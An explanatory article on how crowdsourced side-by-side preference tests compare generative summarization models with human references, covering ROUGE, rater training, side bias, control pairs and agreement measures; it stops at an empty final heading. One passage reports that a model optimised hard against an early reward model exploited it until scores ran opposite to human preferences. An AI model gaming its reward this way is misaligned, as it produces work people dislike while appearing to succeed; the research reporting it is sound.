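# What crowdsourced side-by-side preference tests can show about a generative model and human reference texts

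## What does it mean to say that a model beats the human reference?

A generative text model is a computer program that takes an input and produces text, such as a summary of an article or a translation of a sentence. Most current ones are language models. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a language model treats a text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or characters) and learns to predict each token from all those before it. To write, it predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. The developer still has to find out whether the resulting text is good.

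One common way to compare a model's writing with a person's is the side-by-side test. A rater sees two texts for the same input, one by the model and one by a person, and says which is better. The rater is often a crowdworker, someone who does short paid tasks through an online platform. If raters pick the model's text more than half the time, the developer can report that the model beats the human reference, and readers may take this to mean that the model writes better than people.

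In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) reported that their models' summaries of Reddit posts significantly outperformed the human-written ones. Whether models now match or surpass human summarizers in general is still disputed. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) reject that broader claim in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*.

### References and overlap scores

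A reference is the human-written output that a dataset pairs with an input. Developers train models to imitate references, and they also grade models by measuring how close the output comes to the reference. Both uses require many examples, so developers have collected text that people wrote for other purposes. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) describes how the makers of the large news datasets scraped articles and paired each one with whatever summary-like text was available. In the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, the references are the bullet points that accompanied the articles. The makers of XSum removed the first sentence of each BBC article and used it as the summary of the rest. Stiennon and colleagues used 123,169 Reddit posts whose writers had added a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a summary of a line or two for readers in a hurry.

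For many years, researchers usually graded summaries with ROUGE (Lin, 2004), which counts the words and word sequences that a machine summary shares with human-written ones. A computer can quickly score thousands of summaries this way. But if the reference contains "close the pool" and the model writes "shut the pool", the verb earns no credit, although the meaning is the same.

Several groups checked how well these counts track human judgment. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryscinski, Keskar and colleagues (2019) had five judges rate each summary on four qualities and found only a weak correlation between the ratings and ROUGE. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) looked only at pairs of systems whose automatic scores differ by the small margins usual in practice, and their best estimate of the correlation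 was near zero. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with their raters about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation, but only about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, on summaries from their newer models.

Goyal and colleagues showed that even large ROUGE differences, of the five points or more that researchers generally trusted, can be misleading. They compared a version of GPT-3, a general-purpose OpenAI model working from a one-line instruction, with two models trained on standard summarization datasets. By majority vote, crowdworkers picked GPT-3's summary as the best for 58% of 100 recent CNN articles and 57% of 100 BBC articles, at least 20 percentage points ahead of the next model. Yet on the standard test sets GPT-3 scored about seven points lower than the earlier models on ROUGE-L, a common variant of the measure. It even scored below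 the published results for lead-3, which simply copies the first three sentences of the source. The crowdworkers saw no human references in this study, so the result discredits ROUGE but doesn't show how GPT-3 compares with people.

The criticism has held up. Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, rebuilt summaries one sentence at a time and found that ROUGE tended to fall as the summary became more complete, probably because of how the score adjusts for length. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, describes a different problem from years earlier, when models trained to maximise overlap scores learned to produce disfluent text that scored well.

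People can judge texts by scoring each one or by choosing between two. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained scores. Comparisons were easier to make and almost as useful as scores for training on synthetic tasks. Cachola and colleagues also cite evidence that pairwise choices are more reliable than ratings on an absolute scale.

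### One comparison in full

The following item is invented, but a rater in a summarization test would see something much like it.

> *Source text:* The Harwick town council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane swimming pool at the end of September. Officials said the council could not afford the £1.9 million that engineers had quoted for a new roof. Councillor Ana Reyes, who voted against the closure, said that about 400 children take lessons at the pool each week. The nearest other public pool is in Denby, eleven miles away. The council will hold a public meeting on 12 September to hear ideas for a replacement.
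>
> *Summary A:* Harwick, a town of 21,000, is losing its pool because a new roof would cost too much. Residents can suggest a replacement on 12 September.
>
> *Summary B:* The Harwick town council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane swimming pool at the end of September. Officials said it could not afford a new roof. About 400 children take lessons there each week, and they will now have to travel to Denby.
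>
> *Question:* Which summary is better, A or B?

Summary A is the reference and Summary B is the model's output, though the rater does not know that. The rater gives a holistic preference, which is a single overall choice instead of separate answers about each property of the text. Only the choice is recorded, not the reason for it. One rater might choose B because it mentions the children. Another might choose A because it is short, or because the last clause of B looks suspicious.

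Instructions can guide raters' choices, but raters still have to weigh one quality against another. Stiennon and colleagues asked their raters to consider a summary's essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, with more weight on the earlier items, and told them there was no fixed rule for resolving conflicts. They published one deliberately hard case, a post by a bride-to-be who dreaded shopping for a dress. One summary was inaccurate about her doubts, while the other was accurate but missed the gist of the post. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three the accurate one.

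The win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters choose the model's output over the reference. A reported win rate should come with the rule for counting ties, because excluding ties and splitting them evenly can give different percentages for the same ratings.

An overall preference may or may not reflect the more specific properties people have in mind when they call a text well written. The Harwick summaries differ on several of these properties.

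Abstractiveness is the degree to which a summary restates the source in new words instead of copying its sentences. Summary A is abstractive, while Summary B is largely extractive (the opposite) because it copies its first sentence verbatim. Goyal and colleagues measure abstractiveness by the percentage of word sequences in a summary that do not occur in the source. Lead-3 would score close to zero on this measure.

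A summary is faithful if the source supports every statement in it. Summary B is unfaithful because the article never says that the children will go to Denby; they might stop swimming, or a school might have a pool. Summary A is also unfaithful, because its population figure is not in the article. A summary is factual if its statements are true. A study of factuality has to state which evidence it uses, because some researchers check only against the source and others consult outside evidence. If the census gives Harwick's population as 21,000, the figure in Summary A is factual when checked against outside evidence but still unfaithful to the source.

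Cohesion means the explicit links between sentences, such as pronouns, repeated terms and connectives. In Summary B, "it" refers to the council and "there" to the pool. Coherence means that the text as a whole makes sense to its reader. A text can have one without the other. For example, "The pool closes in September. September has thirty days. Thirty days is a long holiday" links each sentence to the next by repeating a term, but makes no overall point. On rating forms, "coherence" often has a looser meaning. Stiennon and colleagues asked how easy a summary was to read on its own, which is closer to readability, while Kryscinski and colleagues meant the collective quality of all the sentences.

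### Raters' choices as training data

Developers also use these choices to train models. In Stiennon and colleagues' procedure, raters compare pairs of outputs, and the developers fit a reward model, a second program that scores outputs, so that the outputs raters preferred tend to score higher. The developers then adjust the text model, through repeated trial and feedback, until its outputs score higher. If the reward model gives two summaries the scores r(A) and r(B), its predicted probability that a rater will prefer A is 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A scores one point higher.

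The same kind of judgment can therefore both train a model and evaluate it, and Lambert notes that companies use side-by-side interfaces for both. Ziegler and colleagues, whose raters came from the data-labelling company Scale AI, called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people who had trained it. A good result shows that the model has adapted to those people's judgments, but not that the judgments capture what the developers care about. Training also rewards the model for exploiting any quirks in the labelling.

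Gehrmann connects this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Stiennon and colleagues saw a version of this when they optimised a model against an early reward model. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with much more, raters liked them less, and the reward model's scores eventually ran opposite to human preferences. New human comparisons revealed that failure, which is a good reason to keep running them. But they cannot reveal a mistake that raters keep making, because the training and test data would both contain it.

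### From a choice to a claim about people

A win rate above one half describes a collection of choices. Concluding from it that a model writes better than people requires several further claims, each of which needs its own assumption. Below, A stands for the model's text and B for the reference.

1. *Raters chose A over B.* This assumes that the recorded answers are real judgments: that raters read the source and both texts, and that neither carelessness nor the position of a text on the screen decided the matter.

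2. *A is better than B.* This assumes that raters respond to whatever "better" is supposed to mean, and that they can detect the flaws that matter. A rater who skims the Harwick article will probably miss the problem with Denby. The claim is also only relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer in a comparison is the better of those on offer and may still be wrong.

3. *The model writes better than the people who wrote the references.* The subject has now changed from texts to writers. The assumption is that the references are fair specimens of what their writers could do at the task the model received, with the same instructions, length limit and intended reader. A Reddit user who tacks a line onto a post has not had those instructions, and neither has a journalist whose opening sentence later became an XSum reference.

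4. *The model writes better than people.* This assumes that the reference writers can stand in for people in general, including skilled professionals, and that the tested task can stand in for writing in general.

Some developers and commentators go on to speak of superhuman quality. "Superhuman", like "better than humans", has a definite meaning only when the speaker says which people the output is being compared with and by what measure it is better. Readers can check a more specific claim, such as "better than Reddit users' own one-line summaries, according to trained raters".

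Published conclusions stop at different points in this chain. Stiennon and colleagues stated their main result as a comparison with the reference summaries in one dataset, which is a version of the second claim. Liu and colleagues report that Pu and colleagues went much further in a 2023 preference study. Raters preferred model summaries to human-written ones, and Pu and colleagues concluded that conventional summarization research was no longer necessary.

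## How are side-by-side judgments collected?

Researchers first have to decide what the raters will read, who the raters will be, what "better" means and how answers will be recorded. Each decision can change the result. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI published a long account of how they made these decisions. Most of the newer studies below compare two machine outputs, with no human reference, but they collect judgments in much the same way.

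### Choosing the inputs

A result applies most directly to the kind of input that raters saw. Stiennon and colleagues started with about three million Reddit posts, kept those from forums that a general reader could follow, and dropped any longer than 512 tokens or about topics such as suicide. They also required the writer's own summary to be 24 to 48 tokens long. About two thirds of the remaining posts were about relationships. The limit on summary length probably made the references harder to beat, because the researchers had found that summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor.

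Researchers may also leave out inputs that raters could not judge. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people where an advertisement should appear in a chatbot's answer. Software produced more than three thousand candidate items, and reviewers removed incomplete texts and conversations too specialised for ordinary raters. The raters saw 258 conversations. Excluding specialised conversations is sensible because raters who can't follow the subject can only guess, but it means the results give no evidence about specialised writing.

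Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, looked for prompts that would produce a clear winner. They ranked prompts by how far two models' outputs diverged, using the probabilities each model assigned to its own words. Among the top fifth of prompts, ties were up to 54% less common than in a random sample. Using these prompts saves money when the aim is to rank models, but they aren't typical, so a win rate on them may differ from the rate on everyday prompts. The method also doesn't extend directly to human references, because human-written text comes without word probabilities.

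Users can supply the inputs themselves. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally shows users two answers to their own question, each from a different model, and asks which they prefer.

The developer also has to decide which outputs to show. *SIPO* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared image and video generators on 200 prompts and ruled out picking outputs by hand. Without such a rule, a developer could generate ten summaries, choose the best and compare it with the only one the human wrote.

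### Recruiting and training the raters

OpenAI's raters differed from typical crowdworkers. Stiennon and colleagues hired them through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labelling companies, and paid them by the hour regardless of how many comparisons they finished. Of the 21 raters who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and about 85% had a university degree. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, paid six in-house raters at Google by the day, so that nobody earned more by rushing.

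The OpenAI team supervised its raters closely because of an earlier disappointment. In the 2019 project by Ziegler and colleagues, raters had liked summaries that the researchers themselves considered fairly poor. The new procedure had five parts:

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters, discussed disagreements with them and drafted instructions for a larger group.
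2. New raters did paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.
3. In the main task, raters read the summaries without the post and wrote a "naive interpretation", saying what they took each one to mean. Only then did they read the post and choose.
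4. Most pairs went to a single rater, but 10 to 20% of each rater's items came from a shared pool. This let the researchers see how often raters agreed and show them where they differed.
5. The researchers occasionally judged pairs alongside the raters. They also answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the lowest-performing raters.

The naive interpretation can expose ambiguities that a rater would miss after reading the source. In the invented Harwick example, Summary A mentions the cost of a new roof and then says residents can "suggest a replacement". A rater who hasn't read the article might think this means a replacement for the roof, when it means one for the pool.

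By the end, the raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. But this training and selection also makes the test depend more on the researchers' taste. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this by defining their goal as summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". Raters who discuss hard cases in the chat room learn to apply the instructions in the same way, but their opinions become less independent. Yang and colleagues gave their 12 raters a short guide with a few examples and had them work alone.

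Employment can influence what raters report. Gooding and colleagues gave their six raters a new tool for highlighting words. All six called it useful in written feedback, although one had not highlighted any words during the study. The researchers suspected that some raters felt they had to praise the tool to keep their jobs. A rater who could tell which summary came from the employer's model might feel similar pressure.

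### Writing the instructions

Stiennon and colleagues defined their six criteria as follows, starting with the one that carried the most weight:

1. *Essence:* whether the summary is "a good representation of the post".
2. *Clarity:* whether it is "reader-friendly" and expresses its ideas clearly.
3. *Accuracy:* whether its information matches that in the longer post.
4. *Purpose:* whether it does the same job as the post, such as asking for advice.
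5. *Concise:* whether it is "short and to-the-point".
6. *Style:* whether it sounds like the original post.

Researchers decide much of what "better" means when they write such a list. Accuracy comes third here, so a rater may reasonably choose a summary with a small error if it captures the post well. Brevity comes fifth, which matters in the Harwick example because Summary A has 25 words and Summary B has 46. Raters would tend to choose A if they put brevity first, but might choose B for its fuller account if they put essence first.

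When the team moved from Reddit posts to CNN/Daily Mail articles, it asked raters to put less emphasis on how smoothly the sentences flowed, so that they would not mark down the news references for their bullet-point form. This was fairer to the references, but it means the Reddit and news results use slightly different definitions of a good summary. Such differences are common across the field. Gooding and colleagues cite a survey that found more than 200 variations in terminology among the guidelines researchers had given to raters.

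Researchers can also ask about several qualities separately. Ai and colleagues asked six questions about each pair, including which version read more naturally, which advertisement was easier to notice and which version the rater preferred overall. When the advertisements carried no "sponsored" label, raters most preferred a position late in the answer, but said they would be more likely to click an advertisement at the very end. Asking only about overall preference would not have revealed this difference.

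### Hiding who wrote which text

In a blind test, raters do not know which text came from which source. Otherwise, their opinion of AI might influence their choice. Scale AI hides the names of both models until the user has voted. It also lets users decline a comparison only before they see the answers, so they can't skip a pair they dislike.

Removing the names may not be enough to hide a text's source. Stiennon and colleagues noticed that the models in their news comparison handled capital letters and punctuation differently, so they converted every model's output to lower case and restored the capitals using the same rules.

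Researchers cannot remove a text's style without rewriting the text. After hundreds of comparisons, a rater may recognise a model by its favourite phrases or its habit of copying whole sentences. Even a rater who doesn't recognise the model can see which text is longer or more neatly formatted. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French government's website for comparing chatbots, warns that voters may favour longer, more confident or more conversational answers, or ones with more emojis, even when the information is no better. Some voters may not read both answers carefully.

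Scale AI found that an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won only 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. Some of this advantage may be deserved, because a longer answer can contain more useful material. Users also tended to prefer answers that had richer formatting or took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take the delay as a sign of deeper thought, but acknowledges that something else could explain the pattern. *compar:IA* raises the opposite possibility, that faster answers seem more fluent or reliable. Showing two finished texts at the same time avoids this problem.

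Researchers can adjust for visible differences after collecting the judgments. Stiennon and colleagues' models had learned to write summaries near the upper length limit, and raters liked the longer summaries. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from the sources of the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. They then set the logarithm to zero to estimate what raters would have chosen if the lengths had been equal. The larger model's win rate fell by about five percentage points, to about 65%. Scale AI makes a similar adjustment for length, formatting and loading time. Such adjustments cover only the features that researchers think to measure, and tone is much harder to measure than length.

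### Placing the texts

Side bias is a tendency to choose the text on one side of the screen regardless of its content. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) reports a left-side bias among the outside workers who label search results for Microsoft Bing. *Position biases in sequential location selection*, a psychology paper, notes that people choosing among equivalent options often favour certain positions. Side bias is therefore most likely to matter when two texts seem equally good, or when the rater has not read them.

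Suppose that attentive raters choose the model's text 70% of the time, but that 20% of all raters click left every time without reading. If everyone judges the same number of pairs, the attentive raters contribute 0.8 × 70 = 56 percentage points to the model's win rate, wherever its text appears. The contribution of the left-clickers depends on the placement:

| Position of the model's text | From attentive raters | From left-clickers | Win rate |
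|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 56 points | 20 points | 76% |
| Always right | 56 points | 0 points | 56% |
| Random side | 56 points | 10 points | 66% |

When sides are randomised, the model's text is equally likely to appear on the left or the right in each comparison. Careless raters who always click the same side then favour neither text on average, but their answers still pull the result towards 50%. If they make up 20% of raters and the others choose the model 70% of the time, the expected win rate is 66%. In general, if a share *c* of raters always click the same side and the others choose the model with probability *p*, the expected win rate is 0.5 + (1 − *c*)(*p* − 0.5).

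Always showing the model's text on the same side can even reverse the result. If 20% of raters always picked the text on the left and the rest chose the model's text 40% of the time, the model would win 52% of comparisons when its text was always on the left. With randomised sides, its expected win rate would be 42%, which correctly shows a loss.

Randomising also lets researchers measure side bias. In the first example, the model wins 76% of the time on the left and 56% on the right, a 20-point gap that equals the share of left-clickers. Ai and colleagues randomised the order of their two versions and added a term, δ, to their statistical model for any remaining order effect. If the two versions have strengths *v*<sub>A</sub> and *v*<sub>B</sub>, the odds that a rater picks A over B are e<sup>δ</sup> × *v*<sub>A</sub>/*v*<sub>B</sub>. When δ is zero, order makes no difference. When δ is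 0.2 and the versions are equally strong, A wins about 55% of the comparisons that do not end in a tie.

Careless answers remain uninformative even when researchers estimate the bias. Yang and colleagues randomised the sides and discarded answers from raters who chose the same side almost every time. Other researchers hide control pairs with a known right answer among the real ones.

Side bias is not always large. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) measured how often crowdworkers chose the same position twice when they judged pairs of answers in both orders. Someone choosing at random would pick the first position both times in about 25% of pairs, and the second position both times in another 25%. The crowdworkers picked the position they favoured more both times in 20% of pairs. This isn't evidence of a strong bias, but it is well above the 0% that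 perfectly consistent judgments would give.

The direction of the bias can vary too, so researchers can't assume they know which position will benefit. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) showed people two chatbot answers one after the other and asked them to score each out of 100. The second answer tended to score higher, by an estimated 2.6 points.

### Recording a choice

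In a forced choice, the rater must pick one of the two texts. *CurmElo*, a paper on ranking by forced choice, cites psychological research in which this format was less biased than rating scales but also less reliable, so forced choice may need larger samples. A rater who sees no difference has to guess, so any bias toward one side of the screen has more effect on the result.

Many researchers therefore allow ties. Yang and colleagues told raters to choose "tie" if the two results were essentially indistinguishable. Scale AI offered two kinds of tie, "both good" and "both bad", as did Boubdir and colleagues. The distinction is useful because a single "tie" option doesn't show whether the model matched a good text or a poor one.

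A graded scale can record more than which text a rater prefers. OpenAI's raters used a nine-point scale to show how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. A rater may be certain that one summary is only slightly better, so confidence doesn't measure the size of the difference. Raters also use such scales differently, so Stiennon and colleagues worked out, for each rater, the confidence level above which they could expect the rater to agree with the researchers 80% of the time. They used only judgments above that level when selecting reward models.

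Broukhim and colleagues asked raters to score each answer on a slider and then pick a winner or declare a tie. The slider showed no numbers, so that raters would not fix on a particular figure. When raters picked a winner between written answers, their two scores differed by 42 points on average, with a median of 34. When they declared a tie, the average gap was about 3 points. A simple win rate counts a narrow preference the same as an overwhelming one. Other people heard the same answers read aloud, and when they picked a winner, their scores differed by only 28 points on average. The way researchers present a text can thus affect how readily people pick a winner.

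The design of the rating screen may also matter. Gooding and colleagues' raters first chose the best of five summaries on a familiar screen. They then used a new screen, where they could highlight words and rank as many of the best summaries as they liked. Agreement between raters fell, but the cause is unclear because the screen and the task both changed and the raters had no practice with the new versions.

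### Deciding how many raters see each pair

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgment per pair so that they could cover more pairs. Ai and colleagues' totals also work out to one judgment per question for each pair. In Yang and colleagues' study, all 12 raters judged every pair.

The right number of raters per pair depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who can afford 900 judgments could collect one on each of 900 pairs or nine on each of 100 pairs. The first plan usually gives a more precise overall win rate, because nine judgments of the same pair partly repeat one another. The second plan gives better evidence about each pair and shows how much raters differ.

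Broukhim and colleagues estimated how much extra raters help by measuring how reliably people's scores distinguished one answer from another, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A single rater's reliability for written answers was 0.24, which they class as poor. By a standard formula, if one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Four raters would reach about 0.56, which counts as moderate, and nine would reach about 0.74, which is close to good. These figures come from people recruited online to rate chatbot answers, so a study that uses trained raters to judge summaries might need fewer of them.

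When several raters judge a pair, researchers also have to decide how to combine their answers. Suppose each rater independently has a 60% chance of choosing the model's text on every pair. If researchers count every vote, the model's expected win rate is 60%. If they take the majority of three votes for each pair, it rises to about 65%, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed.

Yang and colleagues took a majority vote twice, first within three groups of four raters and then across the groups. Under this rule, if two groups favour A by three votes to one and the third favours B by four to none, A wins the pair even though the 12 raters are evenly split.

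## What do control pairs and agreement checks catch, and what do they miss?

Randomising the sides stops careless raters from favouring either text, but their answers still pull the win rate towards 50%. Researchers therefore try to find these raters by using control pairs and measuring how often raters agree.

### Building control pairs

A control pair sets a good text against a plainly worse one. For the Harwick article, researchers could show Summary A beside any of these:

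- *A damaged text:* "Harwick, a kettle of 21,000, is losing its pool because a new violin would cost too much."
- *A mismatched text:* a well-written summary of some other article, such as one about a new library.
- *An off-topic text:* a few sentences of advice on learning to swim.

The mismatched text is a better test of whether raters read the source than the damaged text, because rejecting it requires some idea of what the article is about, whereas a rater can reject the damaged text without opening the article.

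In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for short paid tasks, score translations from 0 to 100. About 20 of every 100 items were either exact repeats or translations damaged by replacing random words. A reliable worker should give the repeats similar scores and mark the damaged translations down. *Milimili. Collecting Parallel Data via Crowdsourcing* (2023) describes an entrance test for people who check translations. Five of the test's ten translations were wrong: two belonged to different sentences, one was in the wrong language, and two came word for word from an online dictionary.

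Human-written texts can also serve as controls. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) asked raters to compare whole conversations. Each rater's first pair contained a conversation between two people and one between a person and a weak chatbot, and the right answer was the conversation between two people. In a test of whether a model beats people, such a control is safe only if the machine's text is so bad that nobody could reasonably prefer it. Otherwise researchers would exclude raters for preferring machine writing.

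Some researchers use instructed checks, which tell the rater to pick a particular answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a control should have a near-certain answer and look like an ordinary item. In their experiments, such controls revealed raters' behaviour better than instructed checks.

The number of controls varies widely. Li and colleagues used one per rater. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech labelling, used about ten instructed checks per 100 items in the entrance test, five in the pilot and three in the main study. More checks give better evidence about each rater, but they use up paid judgments.

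### Removing raters who fail

Li and colleagues discarded all the answers of anyone who failed their control. *Play Favorites* (2025) removed people who failed repeatedly and had others redo their work. Haq and colleagues also replaced rejected judgments with new ones, and they had to replace a lot because only 42 of the 225 workers who read the translations as text passed the quality checks.

The failure rate depends on what the check measures. In *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025), 84 raters failed a test of telling good translations from bad ones, but only 8 failed a test of scoring repeated items consistently. A rater who gives every translation 70 out of 100 would pass the consistency test without distinguishing good translations from bad ones.

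A pass mark also determines how many good raters a researcher loses. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) collected choices between two images that shared a text prompt. Twenty professional artists first labelled 600 pairs. Applicants then judged 20 of those pairs, drawn at random, and had to match the artists' answers on at least 16. If an applicant has the same chance *q* of matching the artists' answer on each pair, the chance of passing is the sum, for *k* from 16 to 20, of C(20, *k*) × *q*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *q*)<sup>20−*k*</sup>, where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pairs out of 20.

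| Chance of a right answer on each pair | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.6% |
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

Suppose 200 guessers and 800 people who are right 80% of the time took the test. About one guesser and 504 of the others would pass, so the test would remove almost all the guessers but also nearly 300 fairly good raters. Ma and colleagues report that the artists converged 80% of the time. If this means that a typical artist matched the final answer on 80% of pairs, more than a third of such artists would fail the test.

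A shorter test is enough when the pairs are easier. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) describes a test of four pairs, each with one clearly better response. Workers had two tries to get all four right. Someone who guessed on every pair would pass about 12% of the time, while someone who was right on 98% of such pairs would almost always pass. With a single control pair, as in Li and colleagues' study, half of guessers would pass.

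Control pairs can also show how much guessing remains. In one of the models that Liu, Cai and colleagues describe, a rater judges properly with probability θ and otherwise picks at random. If attentive raters always get the control pairs right, the expected score on them is θ + (1 − θ)/2. A score of 90% therefore implies that θ is 0.8, so a fifth of the answers are guesses. If the observed win rate were 62%, the win rate among attentive answers would be 65%. This correction works only if raters take the same care over real pairs as over control pairs.

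### The limits of an obvious test

A control pair in which one text is obviously better tests whether a rater is paying attention, but it doesn't show whether the rater can choose well between two good texts, which is the harder task when comparing a strong model's text with a human reference.

In Haq and colleagues' study, the workers who passed the control checks could tell intact translations from ones with random words swapped in. Yet they ranked a professional-style human translation below all the machine systems, whether they read or heard the translations. The researchers concluded that crowdworkers struggled to distinguish human from machine translation. The design may have contributed to the low ranking, because workers judged each translation against another human translation and could mark down a freer version for departing from it.

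Some careless people also pass these checks. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested trap questions in a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 American adults. In response to one, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Removing the 18% of respondents who fell for at least one of four traps cut the share of irrelevant or otherwise suspect written answers from 12% to 7%. Mercer also warns that many attention checks confuse genuine respondents. These percentages come from poll respondents and may not apply to raters.

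Researchers can make control pairs harder, for example by changing one number in an otherwise good summary. But conscientious raters start to miss the difference as it becomes subtler. If the difference is a matter of taste, they may reasonably disagree with the official answer. Ma and colleagues' entrance test, like OpenAI's selection of raters, therefore favoured people with a particular taste.

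### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two raters give the same answer. Two people choosing at random between two texts will agree half the time, so researchers often correct for chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two raters, is

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha works on similar lines for any number of raters, even if they judged different numbers of items. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

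The correction for chance agreement depends on how researchers record the answers. Suppose two raters each choose the model's text 80% of the time and agree on 74% of pairs. If answers are recorded as "model" or "reference", chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and kappa is only about 0.19. If they are recorded as "left" or "right", with randomised sides, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.48. The lower kappa shows that the raters agree mostly because both usually favour the model, and that they agree much less about which particular references are better. Ai and colleagues point out that two judges who often answer "tie" will also have high raw agreement, even if they rarely see the same differences.

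In Stiennon and colleagues' OpenAI summarization project, raters' raw agreement with researchers was 77% (±2 points) on the set of comparisons that researchers had labelled most heavily. Researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). These ranges overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. If chance agreement is 50%, the two rates correspond to kappas of 0.54 and 0.46. On another set, taking the most common answer of three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

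Agreement also depends on the texts. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest, which compared an early model's summary with the human reference. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples from the same data. Raters split 11 to 11 over two similar summaries of a question about a road trip. They voted 22 to 0 for a clear summary of a post about dating a married man over a muddled one. Low agreement can therefore mean that the texts are about equally good, and researchers who discard every disputed pair will overstate the winner's lead.

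Agreement checks can flag raters who pass the control questions. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, one person passed the attention checks but had an average kappa of only 0.13 with the others on one of the two questions. The researchers excluded that person, but they could not tell from the statistic alone whether the person was careless or understood the question differently.

### Agreeing on the wrong thing

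A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Agreement is evidence of reliability. If every rater picks the longer summary, kappa will be 1, even if the researchers wanted to know which summary is more accurate. In the Harwick example, raters could unanimously choose Summary B because none of them noticed the unsupported claim about Denby. Raters have shared habits like this in practice. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues' raters rewarded summaries that copied from the source.

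Discussion can also raise agreement without making the judgments more valid. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, agreement among the researchers rose to about 95% when they discussed comparisons with one another. They may have corrected mistakes, or some may have deferred to the others.

Agreement also depends on how a question is worded. Li and colleagues tried several versions of each question on a conversation pair with a clear difference. Raters agreed 87% of the time when asked which speaker was more interesting if they had to call one interesting and the other boring, but only 70% when asked which speaker was "more boring to talk to". The researchers kept the wordings that produced the most agreement, but noted that high agreement does not guarantee that people understand a question as intended.

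Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tested how far recruitment could improve summarization ratings on Mechanical Turk. They started with 200 experienced American workers, each with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Even so, 62 of them failed an attention check that told them to select specific answers. The recruitment had two stages:

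1. Workers answered yes-or-no questions about three summaries, covering six qualities such as grammar and faithfulness. Only 26 passed the attention check and differed from the researchers' answers at most once.
2. Those 26 could then take on ten longer tasks, each with four summaries to rate for how well they captured the important information. Twelve finished.

The researchers then asked the 12 to rate how much information the two summaries in each pair shared. Careful recruitment made these ratings more reliable. The eight who completed the work reached an alpha of 0.534, compared with 0.080 among 276 workers who had not gone through the selection. Excluding unselected workers who had worked too fast or done too few tasks barely changed the lower figure.

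It is much less clear that the selection made the workers' ratings correct. On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between the selected workers' ratings and those of experts was 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means an identical ranking. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be fairly strong or negative. The selected workers might have been good judges, but their high agreement doesn't show that they were.

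### Checking for drift

Raters' standards can change during a long project as they gain experience or as new people join. Stiennon and colleagues checked for this by including comparisons between an early model's summaries and human references in most batches. A change in how often raters chose the early model's summaries would probably have meant that their standards had shifted, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

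Small shifts are hard to detect this way. If raters chose the early model's text in 30% of 200 comparisons in one batch, chance alone could easily move that figure by six points in the next batch.

### Raters who use language models

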